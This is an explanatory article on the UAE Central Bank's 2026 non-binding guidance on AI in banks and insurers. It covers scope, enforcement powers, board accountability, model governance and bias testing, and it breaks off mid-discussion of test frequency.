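# The UAE Central Bank's 2026 guidance on the use of AI by financial institutions

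## What did the UAE central bank issue, and whom does it cover?

In February 2026 the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) issued a guidance note on how the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses should use artificial intelligence (AI). The note is mainly about AI that affects customers, such as a model that scores loan applications, a chatbot that answers policyholders or software that sorts insurance claims. It sets out what the central bank's supervisors expect, but it does not bind firms as a regulation would.

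The guidance is best known for three points. Firms should not use AI to pressure customers into buying, target them with unsuitable products or mislead them. Customers should be able to ask for a person to review or explain a decision made with AI. A firm's board and senior managers should be accountable for its AI systems and their outcomes.

According to Axxion's *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026), a paper by a Dubai company that handles motor claims for insurers, the central bank chose "should" over "shall" for all its recommendations. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* kept that wording on boards and human review. Other newspapers made the note sound stricter than it is. Reddy (2026), in *Experts welcome CBUAE's guidelines on use of AI by financial institutions*, wrote that discriminatory systems "must not be deployed", and Gulf News' *8 ways new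 AI rules will change how you bank* said that AI "cannot be used for manipulative sales practices".

The central bank issued the note on 11 February, according to Out-Law's *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, a report from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The CBUAE (2026) announced it on 23 February in a one-page press release, which newspapers then reported. The earlier date matters more to firms. Axxion finds no transitional period in the note, which would mean it applied for twelve days before the announcement.

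### The firms that the central bank licenses

The CBUAE runs monetary policy, manages the country's foreign reserves and supervises a large part of the financial sector. According to ATB Legal's *The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE)*, a new central bank law that came into force on 16 September 2025 brought banking, finance companies, exchange houses, payments and insurance under one statute. That statute, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (6) of 2025* (2025), gives the central bank the function of issuing "regulations, standards, circulars, and guidelines" so that firms act competently and do not harm their customers' interests. The guidance note falls into the last of these categories.

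The note's opening line addresses "licensed financial institutions, including insurance providers". A 2023 regulation on data sharing, in the *Enabling Technologies* chapter of the CBUAE's online Rulebook, used "licensed financial institution" for banks and certain other firms, and a separate word, "licensees", to include insurers. The words "including insurance providers" make clear to insurers used to those older terms that the note applies to them, though they look redundant now that the 2025 law has extended "licensed financial institution" to insurers and reinsurers.

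The term also covers Islamic banks and takaful (Islamic insurance) companies, finance companies, exchange houses, and payment and stored-value firms. Coverage is less clear for businesses that provide services related to insurance. The CBUAE's *Legislation* page, which answers questions about the law, includes "Insurance-Related Professions" among the activities that need its licence. The law's own list of those professions includes brokers, loss adjusters and health insurance third-party administrators, which process claims on an insurer's behalf. Axxion, which administers motor claims, says the note does not address third-party administrators directly and affects them only through their contracts with insurers. That is true for a company without a central bank licence, but an administrator or broker that has one appears to be a licensed financial institution itself.

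The note does not cover companies that only provide software or infrastructure to licensed firms, since the CBUAE states that they need no licence. It therefore covers a bank that uses a credit-scoring model, but not the company that built the model. It also excludes firms licensed only by the federal securities regulator.

### The ten sections

Axxion's paper gives the note's layout: a section of definitions, eight sections of recommendations and a closing invitation to experiment.

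| Section | Subject | Content in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions | The meaning of AI, high-impact decision and other terms |
| 2 | Governance | Firms should have a documented framework that fits their size and complexity, and an inventory of their models |
| 3 | Fairness | Firms should test for bias and should not deploy or keep a discriminatory system |
| 4 | Transparency | Firms should tell customers when they are dealing with AI and consider letting them opt out |
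| 5 | Data | Firms should use accurate data of known origin and protect privacy and security |
| 6 | Monitoring | Firms should watch their models continuously and be able to stop one at once |
| 7 | Human oversight | The degree of human involvement should match the risk to the consumer |
| 8 | Existing frameworks | AI risk should form part of a firm's ordinary risk management |
| 9 | Outsourcing | Firms stay responsible for AI that another company supplies |
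| 10 | Innovation | The central bank encourages firms to use the UAE's AI sandboxes and its Innovation Hub |

### What counts as AI, and as a high-impact decision

The guidance's broad definition of AI covers both machine learning and generative AI, according to the law firm Hadef & Partners (2026). A machine learning system derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Generative AI produces new text, images or other material, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. The guidance therefore covers both a credit model trained on past loans and a customer-service chatbot, though the two fail in very different ways.

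The more important definition is of a "high-impact decision", which is any determination a firm makes with AI that "materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services". The central bank gives two examples, a loan application and an insurance claim.

A bank that refuses a loan because its model scored the applicant as too risky has made a high-impact decision on any reading. The definition depends on the firm's use of AI, so it does not seem to matter whether the model refused the loan alone or a loan officer signed off on its score. The same applies to an insurer that rejects a motor claim because software found the damage inconsistent with the reported accident.

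When an employee uses an AI tool to search the bank's internal manuals, the search falls outside the term because it determines nothing about a customer. But if a claims handler asks the same tool whether a policy excludes flood damage, and rejects the claim because of the answer, the insurer has arguably used AI to decide the claim, which would bring that use within the term. Systems outside the term can still be covered by the note. Axxion reads purely back-office AI as outside the note's main concern but still subject to its governance recommendations.

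Harder cases depend on what counts as "access". Hadef & Partners adds pricing to the examples. Axxion adds settlement amounts, fraud scores that affect a payout and the decision to write off a car. A high enough price can prevent a customer from getting insurance, but a premium slightly above a neighbour's hardly does, and a customer who receives less than they hoped for on a claim has still been paid. "Materially" could be read to include or exclude such cases, and the two official examples do not settle the question.

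The central bank also uses the term more narrowly than the commentary does, only in the provisions on transparency and on opting out of AI decisions. Axxion applies it to bias tests and human review as well, and Hadef & Partners writes that high-impact decisions require meaningful human oversight. Yet in Axxion's item-by-item summary, the recommendation on bias tests has no such limit, and the one on human review covers AI-generated decisions in general. For human oversight, Out-Law quotes the note as referring to "significant implications" for consumers, which is a different test.

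A firm that tests only its high-impact decisions for bias would test less than the central bank recommends. The guidance also supports a customer's request for a person to review a lower-impact decision, such as an automated refusal to waive a fee.

### Firms in the financial free zones

The note does not specify whether it covers firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), two financial free zones in the UAE that each have their own financial regulator and commercial law.

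The guidance probably does not cover firms licensed only in the UAE's two financial free zones, though the central bank does not say so explicitly. Article 2 of the 2025 decree-law excludes the zones and the institutions that their authorities regulate. A firm with only a DIFC licence is therefore not a "licensed financial institution" as that law defines the term, and the central bank would have no obvious basis for directing guidance at it. Some doubt remains because the CBUAE press release refers to licensed institutions "operating in the UAE", and both zones are inside the country.

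Groups that operate both onshore and in a free zone are harder to place. The UAE government's definition of a licensed institution includes the onshore branch or subsidiary of a free-zone company, so an ADGM company with a licensed branch in the rest of the country should follow the note in that branch. For an onshore bank with a branch in the DIFC, the CBUAE explains that Article 28(2) lets it exercise its powers over the branch in coordination with the relevant regulators and within the limits of applicable law. Neither the clause nor the note makes clear whether the AI guidance also applies to such a branch. A bank that uses one credit model for both its onshore and DIFC business may well follow the note in both, because that is cheaper than keeping two models.

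For free-zone firms that sell to retail customers onshore, federal licensing is a more serious concern than the note. Even with a licence from their zone, they may face criminal sanctions for doing financial business without a federal one, according to *UAE Central Bank Issues New Central Bank Law Consolidating Financial Sector Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn.

### What came before

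The central bank's earlier guidance on AI covered institutions in the DIFC and ADGM financial free zones because the central bank issued it jointly with their regulators and the federal securities regulator. The 2021 *Guidelines for Financial Institutions adopting Enabling Technologies* applied to institutions that any of the four regulators licensed and supervised. They covered six technologies: AI, cloud computing, biometrics, big data analytics, distributed ledgers such as blockchain, and application programming interfaces, through which programs exchange data.

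The 2021 guidelines had a chapter on AI and big data, and Out-Law says they covered in detail how firms should govern the roll-out of AI and manage the risk to the institution. They defined AI broadly, as the theory and development of computer systems that can "perform tasks that traditionally use human intelligence", and treated machine learning as a branch of it in which models develop "through learning and experience" with little or no human intervention. The guidelines are hard to reconcile with Hadef & Partners' claim that until recently financial institutions "operated without sector-specific AI guidance".

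The CBUAE and its fellow regulators also set general principles for all six technologies, including AI. Institutions had to comply with data protection law, which already applied to them. They were also expected to have audit, compliance and risk staff with enough expertise to judge the technology, to arrange periodic independent reviews, and to employ and train people with the skills to run it. An institution that outsourced an activity remained responsible for what its supplier did. These principles were to be applied in proportion to the institution's size and complexity and the risk of the activity. Much of this guidance reappears in the 2026 note.

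The central bank's note also grew out of the government's general AI policy. The bank presents the note as aligned with the national AI strategy, which aims to make the UAE a leading country in AI by 2031. In July 2024 the government's AI office issued *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a "guiding framework" for protecting people's rights as AI spreads. The charter applies to all sectors that develop or adopt AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It has 12 principles, according to Government Transformation's *UAE AI Office launches Charter for Development and Use of AI*. CDO Magazine (2024) lists the first six, which include algorithmic bias, data privacy, transparency and human oversight. The central bank's note has a section on each of these four.

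The 2026 note adds some of the detail a bank's compliance officer needs to act on a heading such as "algorithmic bias". Firms should test for bias once a year, and again whenever they upgrade a model, change it materially or introduce a new one. They should write disclosures to customers in plain Arabic and English, and offer some alternative to customers who do not want to be subject to an AI decision.

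The emphasis has also moved towards the customer. The 2021 guidelines' stated objectives were mostly to manage risk, keep institutions sound and encourage innovation, and their list of defined terms did not include generative AI or high-impact decisions.

Axxion describes the novelty of the 2026 note as "consolidation", since most of its substance comes from instruments already in force on personal data, models, outsourcing and consumer protection. That is mostly fair. Out-Law points out that even the opt-out has a precedent in how data protection laws treat automated decisions. The clearest addition, as Axxion also says, is the definition of a high-impact decision, which covers both insurance claims and loan applications.

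## How binding is the guidance?

The guidance note does not bind firms by itself, but much of its advice repeats duties that firms already have under binding rules. A bank that ignores the note may therefore break the law. How much each recommendation matters depends on its wording and on which binding rule, if any, supports it.

In a closing paragraph, reproduced by Axxion, the central bank states that the note "shall supplement and not replace any laws, regulations or directives" and that firms remain responsible for complying with all of those. A bank that breaks a consumer protection rule therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it followed the note. The CBUAE and its fellow regulators likewise placed the 2021 guidelines on new technologies below any binding regulation or standard.

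### From "should" to "encouraged"

Nearly all the recommendations use "should", but some are much firmer than others. The firmest that Axxion quotes is that firms "should at all times retain the clear and immediate ability" to stop using an AI model and have a person step in. "At all times" leaves a bank little room to decide that the advice does not suit it. The recommendation to have a governance framework is looser because the framework can vary with a firm's size and complexity, so a small exchange house can do far less than a large bank and still follow it.

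The wording "should consider" is weaker still. The central bank asks firms only to consider letting customers opt out of high-impact decisions made with AI. A bank can follow this recommendation by considering an opt-out, recording why it would be unworkable and deciding against it. A separate recommendation would still apply, that firms should have some alternative for customers who do not want an AI decision.

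The note's weakest form of guidance is encouragement, which the central bank uses when it encourages firms to try out new systems in the UAE's AI sandboxes, which are controlled test settings. A firm can follow the note without using one.

Summaries tend to blur these grades. The law firm Hadef & Partners writes that institutions "are expected to" do much of what the note recommends. That is fair, since a supervisor's "should" is a kind of expectation. But it also writes that AI systems "must not" have discriminatory outcomes, and Axxion lists the recommendations as "ten obligations".

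The CBUAE probably chose "should" over "must" deliberately in the AI note, because it has used the two words differently before. Its *Consumer Protection Regulation* (2020) uses both in a passage on gender and racial equality. Firms "must not" make credit decisions that discriminate by family status, gender or membership of a minority group, and they "should" collect data by gender, age and ethnicity to see who has access to financial services.

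### Could the central bank fine a firm for ignoring the note?

The central bank probably can't penalise a firm solely for failing to follow the guidance, though the law leaves some room for doubt. Article 168 of the UAE government's 2025 central bank law lets the central bank penalise a firm that violates the law or the "regulations, decisions, rules, standards, guidelines or instructions" that implement it. Since the list includes guidelines, the central bank could argue that a guidance note counts as one.

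The note's wording weakens that argument. A firm violates a rule by failing to do something it had to do, and "should" does not normally mean "had to", still less "should consider". The lack of a transitional period also weakens the argument. Article 132 requires the central bank to set one for firms to adjust to its regulations, decisions and circulars, and Axxion finds none in the note. The omission makes sense if the central bank thought it was giving advice. The note's inclusion in the online Rulebook proves little either way, since the 2021 guidelines are there too.

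If the central bank did fine a firm over the note, the firm could go to the Grievances and Appeals Committee, an independent body with at least one judge. The committee cannot hear challenges to general policies or instructions, so the firm probably could not ask it to strike down the note. But the firm could contest the penalty within 20 working days, and then take the case to the Higher Federal Court. The committee can fine an unsuccessful applicant up to AED 100,000. A ruling in such a case would be the clearest way to settle whether "guidelines" in Article 168 includes a note like this one.

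### What supervisors can do without a fine

Supervisors have less dramatic ways to make firms take the note seriously. Under Article 133, the central bank can send examiners to a firm at any time, and the firm must hand over the records they ask for. If examiners ask an insurer for a list of its AI models, the insurer has to answer, even though the central bank only recommends keeping such an inventory. Having no list to show would make a poor impression. Inventing one would be much worse, because under Article 179 anyone who gives the central bank misleading information faces imprisonment, a fine of at least AED 500,000, or both.

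The central bank can also commission an outside expert to report on part of a firm's business, at the firm's expense. And it can sometimes turn a recommendation into an order. Article 128 lets its board issue instructions to a single firm for prudential purposes, meaning those that concern the firm's financial soundness. The board would have prudential grounds to act on a credit model that badly underestimates defaults, but probably not on a chatbot that gives customers poor answers. Ignoring an instruction issued under the law is a violation that Article 168 plainly covers.

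Hadef & Partners expects the note to become part of "supervisory dialogue and regulatory assessments". Axxion says the central bank's supervisors already use published guidance as their benchmark. Neither gives an example from an examination, so these are informed predictions.

### The binding rules on consumer protection

The most important rules behind the note are the Consumer Protection Regulation, in force since December 2020, and the CBUAE's *Consumer Protection Standards*, which add detail. Both are binding. If a firm breaches either, Article 13 of the Regulation lets the central bank fine it, replace its senior managers or board members, or restrict their powers. The central bank issued the Regulation under a 2018 law that is no longer in force, but Article 183 of the 2025 law keeps existing regulations and standards in force until the central bank replaces them.

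The Regulation never mentions AI. Its duties fall on the firm, whatever tool the firm uses, and several of them match the note closely.

| What the central bank recommends in the AI note | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Firms should not use AI for pressure selling | Firms must "prohibit and prevent abusive sales, marketing and pricing practices" |
| Firms should not use AI to target customers with unsuitable products | Firms must offer suitable options and assess affordability and suitability |
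| Firms should not use AI to mislead customers | Firms must not advertise in a way that is likely to deceive or mislead |
| Firms should not deploy a discriminatory system | Firms must not discriminate by family status, gender or minority membership when they sell products, grant credit or set rates |
| Firms should write disclosures in plain Arabic and English | Firms must give information in plain language and make it available in both languages |
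| Firms should test for bias once a year | No specific duty |
| Firms should tell customers when they are dealing with AI | No specific duty |
| Firms should consider an opt-out from high-impact decisions | No specific duty |

A firm that ignores one of the first five recommendations risks breaching the Regulation. The last three go beyond the Regulation, so a firm that ignores them faces less risk of a penalty. Other binding rules, such as the central bank's Model Management Standards for banks, still cover some of what those three recommend.

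The Regulation protects "consumers", a term that covers individuals and sole proprietors but not limited liability companies. A restaurant run as a sole proprietorship would therefore lose this protection if its owner turned it into an LLC. The central bank has a separate SME Customer Protection Regulation, Circular 2 of 2026, for small and medium-sized businesses.

Read literally, the Consumer Protection Regulation does not bind insurers. It defines "licensed financial institutions" as banks and other institutions licensed under the 2018 law, and insurers had a separate law. The 2025 law widened the term to include insurers, but Article 183 preserves the old definitions in old regulations. Axxion nonetheless tells insurers that the AI note "imports binding obligations" from the Regulation. A non-binding note cannot give a rule more force or extend it to firms it never covered.

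The 2025 law fills part of this gap. Article 149 requires every licensed institution, including insurers, to give customers clear information on the fees, terms and risks of its products. Article 148 requires an insurer that rejects a claim to give its reasons in writing, whether or not it used AI to reach the decision.

### An AI system that mis-sells a credit card

Suppose a bank trains a model on past sales to predict which customers will accept a new credit card, and lets its app send the offers automatically. The model predicts that customers whose accounts are empty before payday are most likely to accept. The app offers them the card with a message that mentions the free first year but not the interest rate. Thousands sign up, and many cannot repay.

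The bank has departed from the AI note's recommendations on selling, and it has very likely broken several articles of the Consumer Protection Regulation. Article 2 forbids luring customers with only the positive side of a product. Article 7 requires the bank to assess customers' needs and obligations before it agrees to lend, and to ensure the credit does not leave them over-indebted. Article 5 requires it to monitor for sales practices that exploit customers' vulnerabilities. These duties apply whether a person or a program chose the customers.

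Other duties fit AI less well. Article 2 also forbids a bank to benefit "knowingly" from customers' ignorance, but the bank could argue that nobody knew what the model had learned. The AI note might weaken that argument, because it advises firms to test and monitor their models, and a bank that did neither would have less excuse for not knowing. The Regulation also requires pay and appraisal policies that discourage mis-selling. The nearest equivalent for a model is whatever the bank trained it to maximise, which the Regulation does not address.

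The central bank could fine the bank, stop it from offering the card, or make it return to customers the money it gained from the violation. It could also fine a responsible executive. It could not impose these penalties on an unlicensed company that only built the model.

A customer who wants compensation can complain to the bank and then to Sanadak, the UAE's dispute unit for banking and insurance. According to the CBUAE, a bank cannot challenge Sanadak's decision if the dispute is worth AED 100,000 or less, a limit that would cover most credit card debts.

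### Customers' personal data

The UAE's Personal Data Protection Law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, may cover less of a bank's data than summaries by Axxion and Hadef & Partners suggest. Both treat the law as binding on firms that use AI, but as enacted in 2021 it excluded personal banking and credit data that has its own legislation. The law might therefore exclude a credit model that a bank trains on loan repayments but still cover a marketing model that it trains on website clicks. The scope of the exclusion depends largely on what counts as separate legislation, and the obvious candidates are the central bank law and the rules made under it.

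Bank customers have some protection whether or not the guidance is binding. Article 147 of the 2025 law makes customer data confidential and, with some exceptions, forbids a firm to disclose it without the customer's consent. Intentional disclosure carries imprisonment, a fine of AED 100,000 to AED 500,000, or both. For an employee who pastes a customer's bank statement into a public chatbot, this article is a greater legal risk than the AI note.

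The Consumer Protection Regulation also requires firms to collect only the minimum data they need for their licensed activities, and to let customers make an informed choice about how firms use and share that data. A bank that wants to collect more data because it might be useful for a new model would have to reconcile that with the limit on collection.

### The penalties, and the AED 100 million claim

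The sanctions in Article 168 of the 2025 law range from a caution to the loss of a firm's licence. The largest fixed fine for a firm is AED 1 billion, or about US$272 million. The central bank can also set a fine of up to ten times the sum involved in the violation or the firm's unjust gain. An "authorised individual", someone the central bank has approved for an influential post at a firm, faces a fine of AED 100,000 to AED 5 million and a possible ban from working at any licensed firm.

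The central bank's governor decides on these sanctions, but only its board can revoke a licence. The central bank can take a fine directly from the violator's accounts and publish the violator's name. The central bank's FAQ page on the law gives the range of fines as AED 100,000 to AED 1 billion, but AED 100,000 is the minimum for an authorised individual. For a firm, the law caps the fine at AED 1 billion and sets no minimum.

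Axxion cites a different maximum fine for insurers, AED 100 million under Article 33 of the 2023 insurance law (Federal Decree-Law 48 of 2023). It warns that the central bank could impose a fine by treating a failure to align with the AI note as poor governance under Article 14. The governance argument is reasonable, since an insurer with no control over its AI may well be breaching a binding governance rule. But Article 185 of the 2025 law repealed the 2023 law in September 2025, almost five months before the central bank issued the note and about eight months before Axxion published its paper. Axxion checked the articles against an edition from September 2024, which would explain the mistake.

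Neither Article 183 nor Article 184, both transitional provisions, preserves the AED 100 million maximum. Article 183 keeps old regulations and decisions in force, which could include any list of insurance violations and fines that the central bank's board drew up under the 2023 law. But it does not preserve that law's own articles, one of which set the maximum. Article 184 gave firms a year to comply with the 2025 law, ending in September 2026 unless the board extended it, but did not bring the old law back.

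The highest fixed fine for an insurer is therefore AED 1 billion, ten times Axxion's figure. Norton Rose Fulbright's *UAE ushers in new era of financial regulation* gives the old limit as AED 200 million, presumably referring to the 2018 law for banks. But these maximums give little idea of what an insurer would pay for failing to run an annual bias test, for example. The central bank would first have to establish that missing the test was a violation, which it might not be.

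### "Not legally binding" or "not optional"?

There is little enforcement to judge by so far. The central bank enforces the binding rules behind the note, and in July 2026 it imposed a fine for breaches of conduct and consumer protection rules. Neither Axxion nor Hadef & Partners cites a penalty over a firm's use of AI, though both wrote within about three months of the note. Axxion calls the depth of enforcement in 2026 "unknown".

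Commentators differ on how binding the note is. Hadef & Partners and AI in Arabia's *Inside the CBUAE's AI Guidance* (2026) both call it "not legally binding". Axxion tells insurers that their decision is "not whether to comply but how", which implies that compliance is not optional.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Axxion accepts that the note is "not binding regulation", and Hadef & Partners advises firms to fix any gaps before supervisors review them. Axxion has a commercial interest in the stronger reading, because one option it gives insurers is to hire a partner that works under the same regulatory regime, which is how it would describe itself.

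Calling the guidance "not optional" is roughly accurate where it covers chatbots that mislead customers, because the Consumer Protection Regulation already forbids that. Joining a sandbox, however, is optional. A bank could also skip the annual bias test without clearly breaking a rule, but it would have to explain itself to an examiner who asked for the results.

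## What are boards and senior managers answerable for?

The central bank recommends that a firm's board and senior managers be accountable for its AI systems and their outcomes. According to *CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026), an article by Modulos, which sells AI governance software, this covers how the firm selects, deploys, resources and monitors a model. Hadef & Partners adds that the firm's use of AI should fit its risk appetite, the amount of risk its board has agreed to accept.

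Accountability for outcomes is the more demanding part. An insurer's board could approve a sensible AI policy, and the insurer's claims model could still reject valid claims for months. The board would have to answer for the rejected claims as well as the policy, and it could not shift the blame to the model's supplier. In practice, someone senior has to be able to explain to an examiner what went wrong and then fix it.

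The note is not binding, so it does not make directors personally liable. Any liability has to come from other law, such as the central bank's existing powers to fine approved individuals and replace board members.

Suppose a bank's credit model rejects women more often than men with the same finances, which probably breaches the Consumer Protection Regulation. A director who saw the figures and did nothing would be in a worse position than one who had no reason to suspect a problem. The note could make it harder for both the bank and its directors to plead ignorance. It does not change the civil and company law that determines whether a customer or shareholder could sue the director.

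### A framework that fits the firm

In Section 2, the central bank recommends a documented governance framework, in effect written rules on who approves an AI system, who checks it and who can stop it. Out-Law reports that the framework should be proportionate to the firm's size, nature and complexity, while Hadef & Partners describes it as proportionate to the firm's use of AI.

Judging an institution by its size or by its use of AI usually gives the same result, but not for a small insurer that lets software settle most of its motor claims. A short policy would be enough for the insurer's size, but its use of AI calls for a fuller framework than a large exchange house needs if it only drafts emails with AI. The words "nature and complexity" allow institutions to be judged by their use of AI, which is the safer reading because the risk to customers comes from what the software does.

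Directors also need regular reports so that they can account for their institution's AI systems. Hadef & Partners suggests that the reports cover performance, bias tests, complaints, incidents and model drift, which is a loss of accuracy as customers or the economy change. Directors would learn little from a single figure for average accuracy. If they saw that complaints about rejected claims had doubled in the month after a software update, they could ask whether the update was the cause.

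The central bank expects a firm's risk, compliance, internal audit and IT staff to understand AI well enough to challenge it, according to Hadef & Partners. They also need some independence. A risk analyst who reports to the head of sales may find it hard to press concerns about a flaw in the sales team's new model.

### The inventory and the risk rating

A board first has to know which AI systems the firm has. The central bank recommends an inventory that gives at least each model's name, purpose and risk rating. Compiling one is difficult because employees can start using AI without telling anyone. Robert Maddox, a partner at the American law firm Bradley, warns in Bank Director's *2026 Governance Best Practices Survey* (2026) that directors who doubt that their staff load documents into AI tools are "missing what's happening".

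Section 8(d) recommends a process for rating the risk of each AI system but doesn't set a scale or a threshold for high risk, so each firm chooses its own. Hadef & Partners treats the potential impact on consumers as the main consideration. The central bank expects more documentation, oversight and human involvement as that impact increases.

This freedom suits small firms, but it makes ratings hard to compare. Two banks could both follow the note and still give the same credit model different ratings. Firms also have an incentive to rate their systems low, since a low rating means less work.

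The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from the central bank. They assume a bank that uses three grades and considers how badly an error could hurt a customer, how many customers it could affect and how easily the bank could correct it.

| System | How the bank uses it | A likely error | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing-text generator | It drafts emails, which an employee approves | It gets an interest rate wrong | Low |
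| Fraud alert system | It flags card payments for an analyst and blocks the riskiest ones at once | It blocks a genuine payment | Medium |
| Credit model | It scores loan applications | It refuses someone who would have repaid | High |

The ratings depend heavily on how the bank uses each system. If the text generator sent emails without approval, one wrong interest rate could quickly reach thousands of customers, and a "low" rating would be hard to defend. If the fraud system could freeze whole accounts, a false alarm might leave a customer unable to pay rent. Freezing an account would arguably be a high-impact decision too, because it affects access to a financial service.

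The credit model belongs in the top grade under almost any grading method, because its mistakes are serious for applicants and hard for the bank to see. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's loan records will not show the error.

### What banks already had to do

Much of this was compulsory for banks before the note. The CBUAE's *Model Management Standards*, issued in 2022, apply to every licensed bank, including Islamic banks and the UAE branches of foreign ones. The Standards use "must" for mandatory requirements and "should" for strong recommendations. A bank that repeatedly fails to comply could face formal enforcement action. Small banks are not exempt, but they may use simple models if they design them properly.

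A bank must take each model through a life cycle and schedule every step in advance. After developing a model, the bank validates it to check that it is fit for purpose and that the bank can explain its results. The bank then puts the model into operation and monitors it. People who did not build the model must also validate it independently at regular intervals. A Model Oversight Committee considers their findings and decides whether to leave the model unchanged, adjust it temporarily, recalibrate it, replace it or withdraw it.

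The CBUAE also bars validators from reporting to the business lines and requires most of the committee's members to come from outside them. A company that supplied a model's method cannot validate the model. Staff may override a model's results, but they must justify and document each override. If they override a model often and substantially, the bank must recalibrate or replace it.

The board's duties build on the CBUAE's *Risk Management Regulation* (2018), which makes a bank's board ultimately accountable for its models even if senior managers approve them. Under the Standards, the board must set the bank's appetite for model risk, approve the most important modelling decisions, and receive a report on model risk at least once a year. It must also ensure that the bank employs enough technical experts and that senior managers know enough to judge important modelling decisions. The chief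 risk officer needs enough technical understanding to form an opinion on those decisions, but the rules on model governance set no similar requirement for directors.

A bank's inventory must cover both current and retired models. Besides each model's name, purpose and rating, it must record who inside the bank is responsible for each step, when each step took place and what past validations found. The bank must also sort its models into at least two tiers by risk. Models that forecast capital always belong in Tier 1, as do those that estimate loan losses on large portfolios for the accounts.

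The tiers reflect how uncertain a model's results are and how much money is at stake, so a tier is not quite the same as the risk rating in the guidance note. A bank might put a model for small emergency loans in Tier 2 because it covers so little money, even though a refusal could matter a great deal to the applicant. The bank would then need either a separate rating for the note or a single rating that also takes customers into account.

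Some AI may also fall outside the Standards, which define a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". Credit and fraud scores fit that definition. The text generator fits poorly, because the bank uses its sentences rather than a number. A supervisor could take a wider view, since the Standards' list of common model types includes marketing models and "Artificial Intelligence". But if the definition decides what is covered, the note adds most for banks in generative AI, which the older rules cover least well.

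### Insurers and payment firms

The Standards do not bind insurers, payment firms, exchange houses or finance companies. They do not cover even a bank's insurance subsidiary, because a parent bank only has to ensure that its subsidiaries that are banks comply.

Suppose a bank and an insurer each buy a model that detects suspicious transactions or claims. The bank must give its model an internal owner, add it to the inventory and validate it before use. The guidance note recommends that the insurer list and rate its model, but the insurer would not breach the Standards if it launched the model untested. Like a payment firm, the insurer could still breach other binding rules if the model harmed customers.

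For these firms the Standards are most useful as a template. An insurer could borrow the internal owner, the independent check before launch and the written record of decisions, and leave out the parts about bank capital. If a small payment firm has nobody to spare for independent checks, it could use an outside validator, as the Standards allow banks to do.

### Models that a firm has "no control over"

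The central bank's note recommends that institutions should not use AI models that they "have no control over". This recommendation could have larger consequences than the rest of the note's advice on governance, but how much it rules out depends on what "control" means.

On a strict reading, a firm needs control over the model itself, including how it works and when it changes. A bank would not have that control over a large language model it reaches over the internet. Thomson Reuters points out that most financial institutions build on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the training data and parameters private. Modulos leans towards the strict reading. It treats opaque models as a governance problem, along with tools that a business unit bought without involving compliance staff.

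A bank that followed the strict reading would have to move its chatbot to a model on its own servers. Even that might not be enough, since the bank would still not have chosen the model's training data.

On a lenient reading, the firm only needs control over how it uses the model. It decides what information the model receives, what tasks it performs, whether a person checks its answers and when to switch it off. The sentence would then rule out only uses the firm has no real say over. One example is an insurance employee pasting claims into a chatbot from a personal account, which the insurer can neither see nor stop. Another is an AI feature in a supplier's software that the insurer cannot turn off.

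The lenient reading is more convincing. The central bank wrote "no control", and a bank that controls a model's inputs and can switch it off has some control. The note also defines AI to include large language models and has a section on AI from suppliers, which would be odd if the central bank wanted firms to avoid most such models.

But being able to switch a model off is not much use if nobody notices that it has changed. If a provider replaces the model behind an insurer's chatbot, the chatbot may start giving different answers about flood cover. A careful insurer would stay on a fixed version where the provider allows it, and test the next version before adopting it. It would also want its contract with the provider to require notice of changes.

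The binding rules for banks are stricter in some cases. Under the Model Management Standards, a bank may consider another company's method fit for purpose only if it fully understands that method. A bank that can collect its own data may only temporarily use a model calibrated on outside data. A bank that asked a large language model to score loan applicants would struggle with both requirements. It could probably use the same model to draft emails, because the drafts are not quantitative estimates.

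### Do boards know enough about AI?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many boards do not, though none looks specifically at firms that the central bank licenses. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA, 2025), which regulates firms in the DIFC, surveyed 661 of them in June 2025. Of the 345 that used AI, 72 (21%) had no clear accountability for it. The number of respondents that named a lack of board understanding as a challenge rose from 20 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, which is still only 8% of those surveyed. Part of the increase may be because many firms started using AI between the two surveys.

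Some firms that relied heavily on AI had no governance framework. AI was critical to at least one area of business in 29 firms. The DFSA gives the share of these without a framework as 26% in its text (about eight firms) and 38% in its chart (about eleven).

Directors across the Gulf sound less confident. *Board Effectiveness Review 2025* (2025), from GCC BDI, an institute that trains company directors, surveyed 193 directors and executives, about a fifth of whom sat on UAE boards and 36% of whom worked in finance. Some 58% were neutral or not confident that their board clearly understood AI's strategic implications, and only 14% felt assured that it did. A board that struggles to understand those implications will probably also struggle to question a credit model, though the two skills are different.

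A Board Intelligence survey of 405 directors and top executives in four regions, published in June 2026, is more favourable. It found that 58% of Middle East boards were reviewing which decisions people should continue to lead. The National (2026) reported that UAE answers were generally in line with the rest of the Gulf. But 80% of Middle East directors said skills gaps had contributed to a delayed, rushed or poor decision in the previous six months. Board Intelligence sells software to boards and surveyed only organisations with revenues above £50 million, so it may have reached better-prepared boards. Its findings are still compatible with GCC BDI's, because a board can discuss AI often without understanding it well.

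Bank Director's May 2026 survey, the only one of these limited to banks, covered 201 directors, chairs and chief executives of US banks. Of these, 21% said their board had a member with AI expertise, and the same share said their board did not oversee AI risks at all. But 60% had changed their policies, reporting or oversight on AI since January 2025.

Directors of UAE banks need monitoring reports they can follow. The CBUAE requires banks to write these reports so that non-technical readers can understand the implications, and to state in each one how well the model is performing. A bank does not need an AI expert on its board to comply with the Model Management Standards.

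## How should firms test AI for bias, monitor it and stop it?

The central bank recommends that firms not deploy an AI system that discriminates against customers or manipulates them, and that they stop using any system that starts to do either. According to Hadef & Partners, this includes indirect discrimination. Section 3 of the note also recommends that firms train their models on representative data and test them for bias.

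### How often to test

Firms should test "once a year or each time a model is upgraded", in the wording that Axxion quotes, and also when they make material changes or introduce new models. The "or" is awkward because, read literally, it lets a firm choose. A bank could test its credit model every January, replace it in February and run the new one untested for eleven months. If it instead tested only when something changed, a model left unchanged for five years would be tested just once, at launch.

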